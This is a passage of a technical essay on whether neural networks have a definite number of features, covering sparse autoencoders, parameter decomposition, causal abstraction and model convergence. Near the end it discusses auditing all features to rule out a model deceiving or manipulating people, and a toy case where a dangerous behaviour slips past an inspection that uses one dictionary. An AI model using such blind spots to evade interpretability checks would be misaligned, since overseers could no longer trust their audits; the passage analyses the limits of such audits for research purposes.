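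How later layers use two latents can settle whether they are one feature in some cases that similarity leaves open. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for words such as "whose" count as one feature if later layers in fact treat them alike.

But a system may also have knowledge for which it has no feature. Dennett called this tacit knowledge. A pocket calculator that adds any two whole numbers of up to eight digits gives the right answer to $10^{16}$ sums without a separate internal state for each. A chess program may rank one move above another because of a long search through possible continuations, without any state that represents the reason. Counting what the calculator tacitly knows gives at least $10^{16}$ items, far more than counting the parts that do the adding.

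This weakens one reason for expecting many undiscovered features. Templeton and colleagues found no latent for some London boroughs, but this shows that their dictionary was incomplete only if Claude 3 Sonnet stores each borough as a separate direction in the layer they studied. The model might instead produce some of the names through the joint action of many weights.

### Features that don't form a dictionary

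A thought experiment familiar to researchers who work on parameter decomposition goes further. It describes a network whose features are all directions but don't form a dictionary. Suppose that a language model has 1,000 directions $f_i$ for animals, all lying in a space of 50 dimensions. The same space has 50 directions $g_j$ for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a particular combination of attributes, so we can write the activation vector in two ways:

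$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}a_i f_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad x=\sum_{j=1}^{50}b_j g_j .$$

Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to retrieve facts about elephants, and others read the attributes. One might link furry animals to allergies, and another might use the size direction for houses as well as elephants. The network uses both sets, but we can't combine them in one dictionary with these activities, because the two sums would add up to $2x$. If we halve all the activities, the dictionary rebuilds $x$, but its activities no longer match the quantities that the circuits use. The circuit for elephant facts, for example, then appears to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the fifty attributes.

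Critics reply that the attributes are the real units, because the network can't represent an elephant without representing its attributes. Defenders answer that describing the circuit for elephant facts in terms of attributes takes 50 connections when one would be enough. There are 50 features if a feature is anything that can vary independently, but 1,050 if it is anything that some circuit reads. Both criteria are based on the network's organisation, so excluding the researcher's interests isn't enough to settle the count.

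The example also helps the argument from use in another way. If real networks are like this, disagreements between SAEs are little evidence about whether a network has definite units, because no SAE could list them all with the right activities. The example also changes how we should interpret Leask's latent for Einstein. If some circuits read "Einstein" and others read "scientist", the network uses both, even if one is a compound that includes the other.

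### Looking for units in the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. The motivation, given in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. An early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into components that added up to the original weights, with only a few active on each input. Each component was as large as the network itself, so the method needed a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced smaller pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes along one direction of its output.

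Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model, though a small one. They write each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta ,$$

where subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. For each token, a separate network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The model's output should then stay nearly the same when we replace $W$ with

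$$W'=\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\Delta ,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,\quad 0\le m_\Delta\le 1 .$$

Training penalises changes in the output under randomly chosen values of $m$, and under values that an adversarial search picks to change the output as much as possible. It also penalises high importance, so that few subcomponents are necessary for any one token.

The requirement to tolerate every combination of removals discourages feature splitting. Suppose that the network has one mechanism, $uv^{\top}$, which it uses for both Mondays and Tuesdays, and that we try to split it into two identical copies, one for each day. The copies add up to $2uv^{\top}$, so $\Delta$ must be $-uv^{\top}$. On a Monday, only the Monday copy is supposed to be necessary, so the Tuesday copy and $\Delta$ may each be fully present, partly present or absent. The mechanism's strength then becomes

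$$1+m_{\text{Tue}}-m_\Delta ,$$

which can be anything from 0 to 2 when it should be 1. If we give each copy half the strength instead, both are necessary every day, so splitting saves nothing. A sparse autoencoder faces no such test, because its training never switches on the latents that the encoder left inactive.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition recovers known mechanisms in toy models, including those that are in superposition or have several dimensions. They also decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They gave its 24 weight matrices (excluding the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back) 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were live after training, and about 205 were in use for an average token. In the second layer's attention, every subcomponent that produces queries or keys spanned more than one attention head, so these units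 don't match the architecture's division into heads.

The most direct evidence on counting comes from varying the number of available subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number, from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed. This is better evidence for a definite number than any SAE has given, because the method leaves the extra units unused.

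The number still depends on researchers' choices. In the figure of 9,972, a subcomponent counts as live if its mean importance is above one in a million. In the figures of 6,500 to 7,000, it counts as live if it is active at least once per million tokens. All these figures count subcomponents rather than whole mechanisms, and a mechanism with several dimensions needs more than one subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping subcomponents into whole mechanisms but seldom used it.

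We could treat the whole network as a single component. It would add up to the original weights, and we would never need more than one component for any input. Only a demand for simplicity rules this out. Each subcomponent is limited to one reading and one writing direction, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens for which a subcomponent is important. If it is fully important on $n$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. For 1,000 tokens this comes to about 9,967, while for two subcomponents that are fully important on 500 tokens each, the total is about 8,969. So the penalty favours division, but the objective also penalises disturbing the output, which limits how far the division goes. Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled general measure of simplicity and don't claim that their choice is optimal.

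The decomposition is also only approximately faithful. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents can do much more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, where 0 would mean identical predictions.

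Complete robustness might not be desirable, since an adversary can exploit slight interference from mechanisms that we would ordinarily call unused. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest deciding how much robustness to require based on which removals we might realistically want to make. That is sensible for an engineer, but it makes the definition of what the network uses depend on the researcher's interests again. They describe their approach as "letting the network itself tell us what the form of its computation is", but the approach can give an answer only after a researcher has set the tolerance and the measure of simplicity.

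By their count, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in the second layer's attention have 15, 48 and 226 live subcomponents respectively. All three matrices read the same vector, so on this decomposition they read it along at most 289 directions, far fewer than its 768 dimensions. But the rest of that layer and later layers also read from the residual stream, along directions of their own. Counting the residual stream's features would mean combining all these directions and deciding when two from different matrices are close enough to be one feature. That brings back the similarity problem, unless the directions happen to form tight groups.

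### Any algorithm in any network

Another way to find the units is to propose an algorithm and test whether the network runs it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind this approach as a common language for mechanistic interpretability that avoids plausible but untested explanations. An algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

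In one task with four items, the answer is "yes" if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal. An algorithm could check whether each pair is equal, then compare the two results. For circle, circle, square, triangle, the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is "no". Replacing the left pair's result with "unequal", taken from another input, makes both results "unequal" and changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". If the network has a state that carries the left pair's result, transplanting that state from the other input should change the network's answer in the same way.

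The state can be spread across several neurons. Researchers apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activation vector into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable, replace them with values from another input, and convert the vector back. They usually measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The maps are normally linear, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

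Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction the test is trivial. For any algorithm and any network, some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as it is for strings of text;
- different inputs give different activation vectors at every layer;
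- at every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network and the algorithm solve the same task.

The theorem covers swaps with values that some input could produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice. The conditions suggest why it holds. Since every input produces a different activation vector, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from that vector and calculate whatever the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map must return a vector that leads to the right output, and such a vector always exists.

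For counting, this means that the same network can run both an algorithm with one intermediate variable and an algorithm with two. Sutter and colleagues tested such a pair on small networks trained on the equality task. One algorithm computed both equalities before comparing them, and the other computed only the left-hand one as a separate step. With linear maps, both algorithms fitted much worse at the third layer than at the first, but with non-linear maps they fitted almost perfectly at every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy for the two-variable algorithm.

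The team then tested models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right continuation is "Juana". The two smaller models never learned the task. Non-linear maps still aligned the proposed algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the models that failed.

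Some alignments failed. An algorithm for the equality task that stored the first item reached only about 50%, apparently because the maps were too small to extract it. In the task with names, maps trained on one set of names failed on another. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

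The same problem arose in philosophy in 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. If any relation may supply the structure, we can define relations on any large enough collection of things to give it any structure we like. Knowing the world's structure would then mean knowing only how many things it contains. Similarly, the theorem about networks implies that a network needs little more than enough distinct states in the right order to count as running a given algorithm, so we learn hardly anything else about how it works from the claim that it runs one.

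Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, $s_1$ to $s_4$, while a program alternates between states A and B. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program does.

A common reply is that a system runs a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. If we had pushed the rock into $s_3$ early, it might not have moved on to a B state. Causal abstraction already includes such a requirement, since it tests what happens when we change a state. The theorem is therefore more troubling than the rock example, because it shows that an unrestricted mapping can make the algorithm fit even under interventions.

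### Where the restriction comes from

The obvious response is to restrict the mappings, for instance to linear ones. Newman's and Putnam's critics similarly insisted on natural relations, in the spirit of Lewis and Sider. For networks, we need to know whether the restriction reflects the network's own structure or only researchers' convenience.

Part of the case for linear maps comes from the architecture, because neurons and the parts of attention heads that produce queries, keys and values can read an activation vector only by taking weighted sums of its entries. A complicated non-linear map may perform calculations that no part of the network performs. When such a map makes a random network appear to solve a task, the obvious explanation is that the map is solving it.

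Changes over the course of training provide further evidence. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, a sufficiently complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own ability, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

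But the architecture justifies a linear restriction only for what a later part can read in one step. Several layers together can extract information that no single neuron could, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If we allow two steps of computation, more maps become legitimate, and the architecture doesn't determine how many steps to allow before a state counts as "used". Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and expect that researchers who can't assume linearity will have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. This resembles the trade-off between error and description length, and requires a similar choice of tolerance.

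A linear restriction wouldn't determine the number of units either. The researcher usually proposes the algorithm, including its number of variables, and fixes how many coordinates each variable gets before fitting the map. A good fit is evidence for that proposal, but an algorithm with more or fewer variables could fit equally well. Removing a circuit has the same limit, since Joshi and colleagues note that it can show an effect but not a unique location.

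The best answer to the triviality result may be to drop the free mapping and ask which distinctions a particular later part of the network makes with its actual weights. Parameter decomposition comes close to this, because every combination of its subcomponents is a possible setting of the original network's weights. It can't make a random network solve a task by adding computation elsewhere. This restriction comes partly from the network and excludes many frameworks, but we still have to choose which later parts to include, how much error to accept and what counts as simple.

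### A fixed vehicle with more than one content

Even if we agreed on every direction the network uses, and so knew how many vehicles there are, the number of contents could still be open. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the underlying difficulty in the 1980s and called it the disjunction problem. Dogs might normally cause a brain state that a horse sometimes causes in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse produces an error. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or horse in poor light", and there is no error. The causal chain also runs from the dog through the reflected light to the image on the retina, and we can't tell from causation alone which link the state represents.

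Landau and Keren raise this problem in machine learning, where the evidence for a state's content is often the inputs that activate it. They also discuss theories that tie a state's content to its function, roughly what it evolved or learned to do. On such a theory, a state whose function is to help an animal respond to dogs can activate in error in response to a horse.

If function depends on history, though, the network alone doesn't fix its contents. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a man. A network that got its weights by chance could likewise match a trained one in every weight and activation. The two would use the same directions, but on a strictly historical theory only the trained one would have contents. On Shea's softer view, a newly made system would have no contents at first but could acquire them as it interacts with its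 surroundings and learns from feedback.

Counting contents by their later use may also give a different number from counting them by their causes. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one subcomponent responds to the word "it". Another responds to words that often come before a form of "to be", such as "there" in "there is" and "it" in "it is". Both interact with a third subcomponent, which responds to verbs such as "is", and their effects on attention mostly overlap. The first two subcomponents have different contents if we go by what activates them, "it" and "there or it", but they may share a single content, something like "a form of 'to be' may follow", if we go by what the next step does with them.

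## Convergence between models as evidence for privileged units

The tests so far have examined one network at a time, and each required a researcher to choose a tolerance or a measure of simplicity. Comparing networks might avoid that choice. Suppose several teams separately train networks with different designs, data and objectives, and the networks end up with the same features. Since no interpretability researcher arranged the match, the best explanation would seem to be that the world fixes the features. A framework that counts those features would then be privileged.

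Convergence between networks would be evidence for privileged units only if the units themselves matched. Two networks could arrange the same inputs in much the same pattern even if we could not match any feature in one to a feature in the other.

### Three claims about convergence

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in 2020 while studying image classifiers. It holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They had found a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image models of different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal. Almost any system that processes images benefits from detecting edges and curves, so finding these detectors in many models doesn't show whether networks also share more specific features, such as one for dogs. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which large enough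 networks reliably devote a neuron, and this definition works only if something like universality is true.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a claim about whole representations. They hold that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They expect this for three reasons: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. In an idealised case, they show what the networks would converge to. A network that learns which observations $a$ and $b$ tend to occur close together ends up with activation vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ such that

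$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one caption, the fraction is the same for images as for captions, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

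The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world lends itself to certain summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, and very different minds will tend to use the same ones as concepts.

Of the three hypotheses, only universality is directly about vehicles. The Platonic hypothesis is about similarities between inputs, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the information a concept carries.

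### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the natural abstraction hypothesis a mathematical basis. They use "latent" in its older statistical sense, for a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, and not for an item in an SAE's dictionary. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what we observe. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

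- Mediation: $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$. Once we know $\Lambda$, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. We can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

We can estimate the temperature of a gas at equilibrium very precisely from either of two well-separated portions. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of the other. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

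The main theorem is about translation between two observers, Alice and Bob, whose models may use different latents. It assumes that they divide their observations into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that they make the same predictions about them, and that each one's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

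The proof relies on Bob's latent carrying everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so Bob's latent must determine it too. For the converse, Bob could choose $X_1$ as his latent, because someone who knows $X_1$ learns nothing about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition. If both Alice and Bob use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

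The theorem also tolerates small errors, but natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity we can work out from either part accounts for everything the two parts share. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to converge on natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that carries all the information one part gives about the other, which suits a system with limited capacity. It's also the most we can recover from every part, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

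This is perhaps the clearest sense in which anyone has proved a concept to be privileged, but it doesn't give a count of features. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two photographs of the same coloured shape that otherwise vary independently. The natural latent is the combination of colour and shape. Alice might store it as two variables with three values each, and Bob as one variable with nine. Each can translate the other's version perfectly, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them has the right number of variables. It doesn't pick out colour as a unit either, since colour alone isn't a natural latent when the photographs also share a shape.

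### How much models agree

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using about 1,000 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten nearest other images, and a language model to find the ten captions nearest to its caption. They scored the two models by the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. The score rose steadily with the language model's ability, but only to 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

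Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the usual measures of similarity between models give larger models higher scores even when their representations are no more alike. One of these, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the inner products between each model's representations of every pair of inputs, centres the resulting table, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. With a limited number of inputs, even unrelated models get a positive score, and the score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

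To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and calculated the score again many times. If $\tau$ is the level that shuffled scores exceed at most 5% of the time, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With $\tau=0.4$, for example, a raw score of 0.46 becomes 0.1. When the reported score was the best match over all layers, they repeated the search over all layers after every shuffle.

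Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were thus more similar to vision models in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close, even among near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the stronger Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

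### A lattice of criteria

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such studies reach different conclusions partly because they apply tests of different strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Here are some of the criteria, from strongest to weakest, for exact agreement when no two distances are equal:

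| What two models must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | The idealised Platonic case |
| All distances, up to a common scale | Linear CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | – |
| For each input, the order of the others by distance | – |
| For each input, its nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

If we square every distance in one model, each point keeps the same nearest neighbours, but the CKA score can fall. Some criteria are neither stronger nor weaker than others, so the full set branches and forms a mathematical lattice.

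The Platonic claim is at the top of this ordering and the main evidence for it is near the bottom, so the evidence could be sound and still leave most of the claim unsupported.

Shi and colleagues also question how much the shuffling test removed. The shuffled CKA score varies between layers, and searching for the best match tends to select the largest shuffled score, so the threshold may rise faster with model size than the raw score does. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four model families. However, two of these families had only three model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

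The local result has weak points too. For one family, BLOOMZ, a simpler normalisation of the middle layer's activations changed the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The overlap also depends on the number of inputs. When Shi and colleagues kept ten neighbours but went from 256 images to 16,384, typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell faster, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. The test also becomes finer with more images, because the ten nearest are closer together. This weakens the earlier reading by A. Sophia Koepke and colleagues, who took a fall of this kind as a sign that models share only coarse structure.

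### What rotation leaves open

Even perfect agreement on the strongest criterion wouldn't tell us how many features a network has. Let $R$ be a rotation of activation space. Then

$$\langle Rf(a),Rf(b)\rangle=f(a)^{\top}R^{\top}R\,f(b)=\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle,$$

because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. Rotating all of a network's activation vectors leaves every inner product as it was, and therefore every distance and every neighbour. All of Shi and colleagues' criteria depend only on the table of inner products, so none of them can detect the rotation. Nor can any of them single out particular directions as the units.

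In the example of the nine coloured shapes, let each colour and each shape have its own direction of length 1, with all six directions at right angles. The inner product of two inputs is then 2 if they match in both colour and shape, 1 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. A dictionary of six latents (one for each colour and each shape) and a dictionary of nine (one for each combination) rebuild the same vectors, so they give the same table of inner products. The table therefore can't be used to choose between the two counts. It does fix the number of dimensions the vectors span, but that number is five, which isn't the size of either dictionary. It is one fewer than the number of directions because every input has exactly one colour and one shape.

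Two networks could share this table exactly even if the next layer reads combinations of colour and shape in the first network and individual colours and shapes in the second. If we count features by what the next layer reads, the first network would have nine features and the second six, yet any measure based on inner products would report perfect alignment.

Model stitching has a similar limit. Researchers use a simple learned map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then check whether the combined network still works. This at least tests whether the later layers can use the early layers' output. But the map can mix directions even more freely than a rotation can, so success doesn't show that the two networks have the same units.

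None of this counts against a definite number of features, since a rotation, like one of Quine's proxy functions, leaves the number unchanged. But these measures would give the same result if there were no units at all.

### Matching features one by one

Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Amil Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Most rotations would mix these neurons with others and destroy the match, so the match is better evidence for universality than any similarity between whole representations. But it shows only that some units recur. Counting all the features would require matches for nearly everything the networks represent.

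Matching latents is harder. The directions in two networks lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so we can't take the cosine similarity between them. We can instead check whether two latents are active on the same inputs. But searching tens of thousands of latents for the best match requires the same kind of correction for chance as searching for the best pair of layers.

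The extraction method can also create or hide agreement between networks. If two networks both represent coloured shapes as sums of a colour and a shape, SAEs with nine latents may learn the nine combinations in both. The latents would then match perfectly because SAEs tend to learn combinations. But SAEs trained on the same network can share fewer than half of their latents, so a failure to match latents across networks doesn't show that the networks differ. Shi and colleagues discuss a finding by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that the latents which rarely recur are concentrated in subspaces that do recur. If that also holds across networks, the networks may share planes or larger subspaces without sharing any particular directions in them.

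The most convincing evidence would be features that match one to one between two networks, stay the same in number when researchers change the dictionary size and the method, and do the same job in both networks. Researchers could test whether matched features do the same job by setting a feature in one network to the activity of its partner in the other and checking whether later layers respond as expected. A rotated or recombined set of directions would be unlikely to pass all three tests.

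### Shared data and shared training

Agreement between models is weaker evidence for privileged units if the models learned from similar sources. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people wrote, often about the same things. Their agreement may therefore reflect a human view of the world, at human scale. Huh and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that researchers often aim for systems that resemble people and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

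Researchers also choose the inputs on which they compare models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activation vectors depend on the inputs as well as the model, and says that models and their capacity alone are unlikely to explain the alignment. It adds that there is no consensus on what "Platonic object" the models are supposed to be approaching.

Convergence can be tested outside human photographs and text. Models that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms are a better test than the similarities between networks and brains that Huh and colleagues cite, because brains get their input from the same human-scale world. Shi and colleagues report conflicting results for these models. One team found strong alignment between two of them, Orb-v3 and MACE, when it averaged the features over each whole structure. Another found almost no overlap when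 it compared the neighbours of single atoms. The teams also used different criteria and data, so we can't yet say whether these models converge.

One can also accept that shared training data explains the convergence and still defend a privileged feature count. The training data is a fact about the network rather than one of the observer's interests, so it can help to make a count privileged. If human photographs and text cause every network to form the same features, those features don't depend on the researcher who later studies them. The shared-data explanation is a serious problem for the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality, but much less of one for the claim that they have definite features.

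Training may also cause convergence. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a simplified type of network whose representations converge perfectly between models, although most solutions with the lowest possible loss don't have this property. In that model, a good fit to the data isn't enough to explain the agreement, so the way training selects a solution must contribute.

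Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and rebuild it. Any invertible matrix can be applied to such a network's activations and undone in its last layer, the same freedom that makes an unrestricted dictionary non-unique. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances at any finite sample size, because each run still depended partly on its random starting weights. When training also penalised large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards, although the activations are still fixed only up to a rotation.

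Networks trained with different objectives can also learn different representations. Shi and colleagues trained small image networks with two objectives that, in theory, should produce the same ordering of distances. On 500,000 images, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of networks. Training on the same data therefore doesn't guarantee that networks learn the same representation, though larger models may behave differently.

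### The choice of scale

The theorem on natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide up what they observe, and the result can depend on that division. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die of unknown bias. One roll reveals very little about the bias, so the bias isn't a natural latent over single rolls, but it is approximately a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. Temperature likewise requires portions of gas with many molecules. Critics argue that an observer has to choose this scale, and that physics describes different scales with different theories that don't always fit together smoothly.

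Suppose a library has albums of dogs and albums of cats, and each dog album shows many breeds. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two photographs from the same album, the natural latent is the kind of animal. If instead every album shows a single breed, the natural latent is the breed. This bears directly on feature splitting, because whether the broad or the narrow feature is natural depends on how the photographs are grouped, even if the animals are the same.

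Convergence theorists have a good reply for temperature. Portions of gas of many different sizes all give the same value, so the observer's choice of size matters little. For the albums, they can say that "dog" and "breed" are each natural over their own observations, and that which latent goes with which collection is objective. Both features are then legitimate, but the total number of features would depend on which collections we include, which the theorem doesn't determine.

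### Agreement without content

Landau and Keren object that alignment between models doesn't establish what the models represent. Even if two models align perfectly, we still face the disjunction problem of deciding what their states mean. The evidence is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis could settle for a modest version, which Landau and Keren themselves describe, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This version implies nothing about the nature of the underlying reality. The idealised case of Huh and colleagues fits it well, since that case concerns only how often observations occur together. But these frequencies don't determine the number of contents any more than they determine the number of vehicles.

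Landau and Keren ask researchers who want a stronger conclusion to identify the individual vehicles, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role in the model. But identifying the vehicles already requires a criterion for when two states are the same vehicle, so alignment between models can't by itself determine how many vehicles there are.

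## Which interpretability claims depend on a fixed number

Every method so far for counting features gives a number that depends on researchers' choices. How much this matters depends on the claim. "Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge" is about one feature, while "we have checked all of the model's features" is about the entire list.

We can test whether a claim needs a fixed number of features by restating it with its framework made explicit and checking whether it still serves the author's purpose. For example, "this layer has 3,636 features" can be restated as the number of latents in one dictionary that passed a firing test. The restated claim still serves Bricken and colleagues' purpose, because they used the number only to say which latents they went on to analyse. If a restated claim no longer serves its author's purpose, the original presupposed a privileged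 framework.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar rule in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They say a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. One of their examples is a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the player's own stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. "The network represents the board linearly" therefore describes the second pair of properties well and the first poorly.

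### What "all features" would have to mean

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deceive or manipulate people. They proposed listing all its features, which would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", a way to make claims about every unit. They added that the list would only be a start, because a model that knows about the world will have features for deception. The useful claim would be that those features play no part in certain circuits.

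Suppose a network represents nine coloured shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, and does something dangerous only when the input is a blue square. An inspector using a dictionary of six latents finds one for each of the three colours and three shapes, all harmless. An inspector using nine latents finds one for blue squares and flags it as dangerous. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, but "no feature is dangerous" is true in the first framework and false in the second. The first inspector can correctly report that all six latents passed, but that report doesn't provide the assurance the plan was meant to give.

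The inspector could also check combinations. Three colours and three shapes make nine pairs. The 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 72 trillion pairs, and a dangerous combination might involve more than two latents.

We could instead count anything a linear classifier can detect as a feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that the result depends on what we mean by detecting. It calls a yes-or-no feature weakly represented if a threshold on some weighted sum of the activations separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. Two features can meet this condition while "both at once" fails it. A stricter condition requires the weighted sum to be close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent. If two features meet the stricter condition, "both at once" is always detectable,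 because their sums add up to nearly 2 only when both features are present.

This criterion gives a long list. We can divide the nine coloured shapes into a "yes" group and a "no" group in 510 ways, and a linear classifier can pick out the "yes" group in 228 of them. It can detect blue squares, for example, but not "blue square or red circle". The vectors for a blue square and a red circle have the same total as those for a blue circle and a red square, so no weighted sum can score both shapes in the first pair above both in the second.

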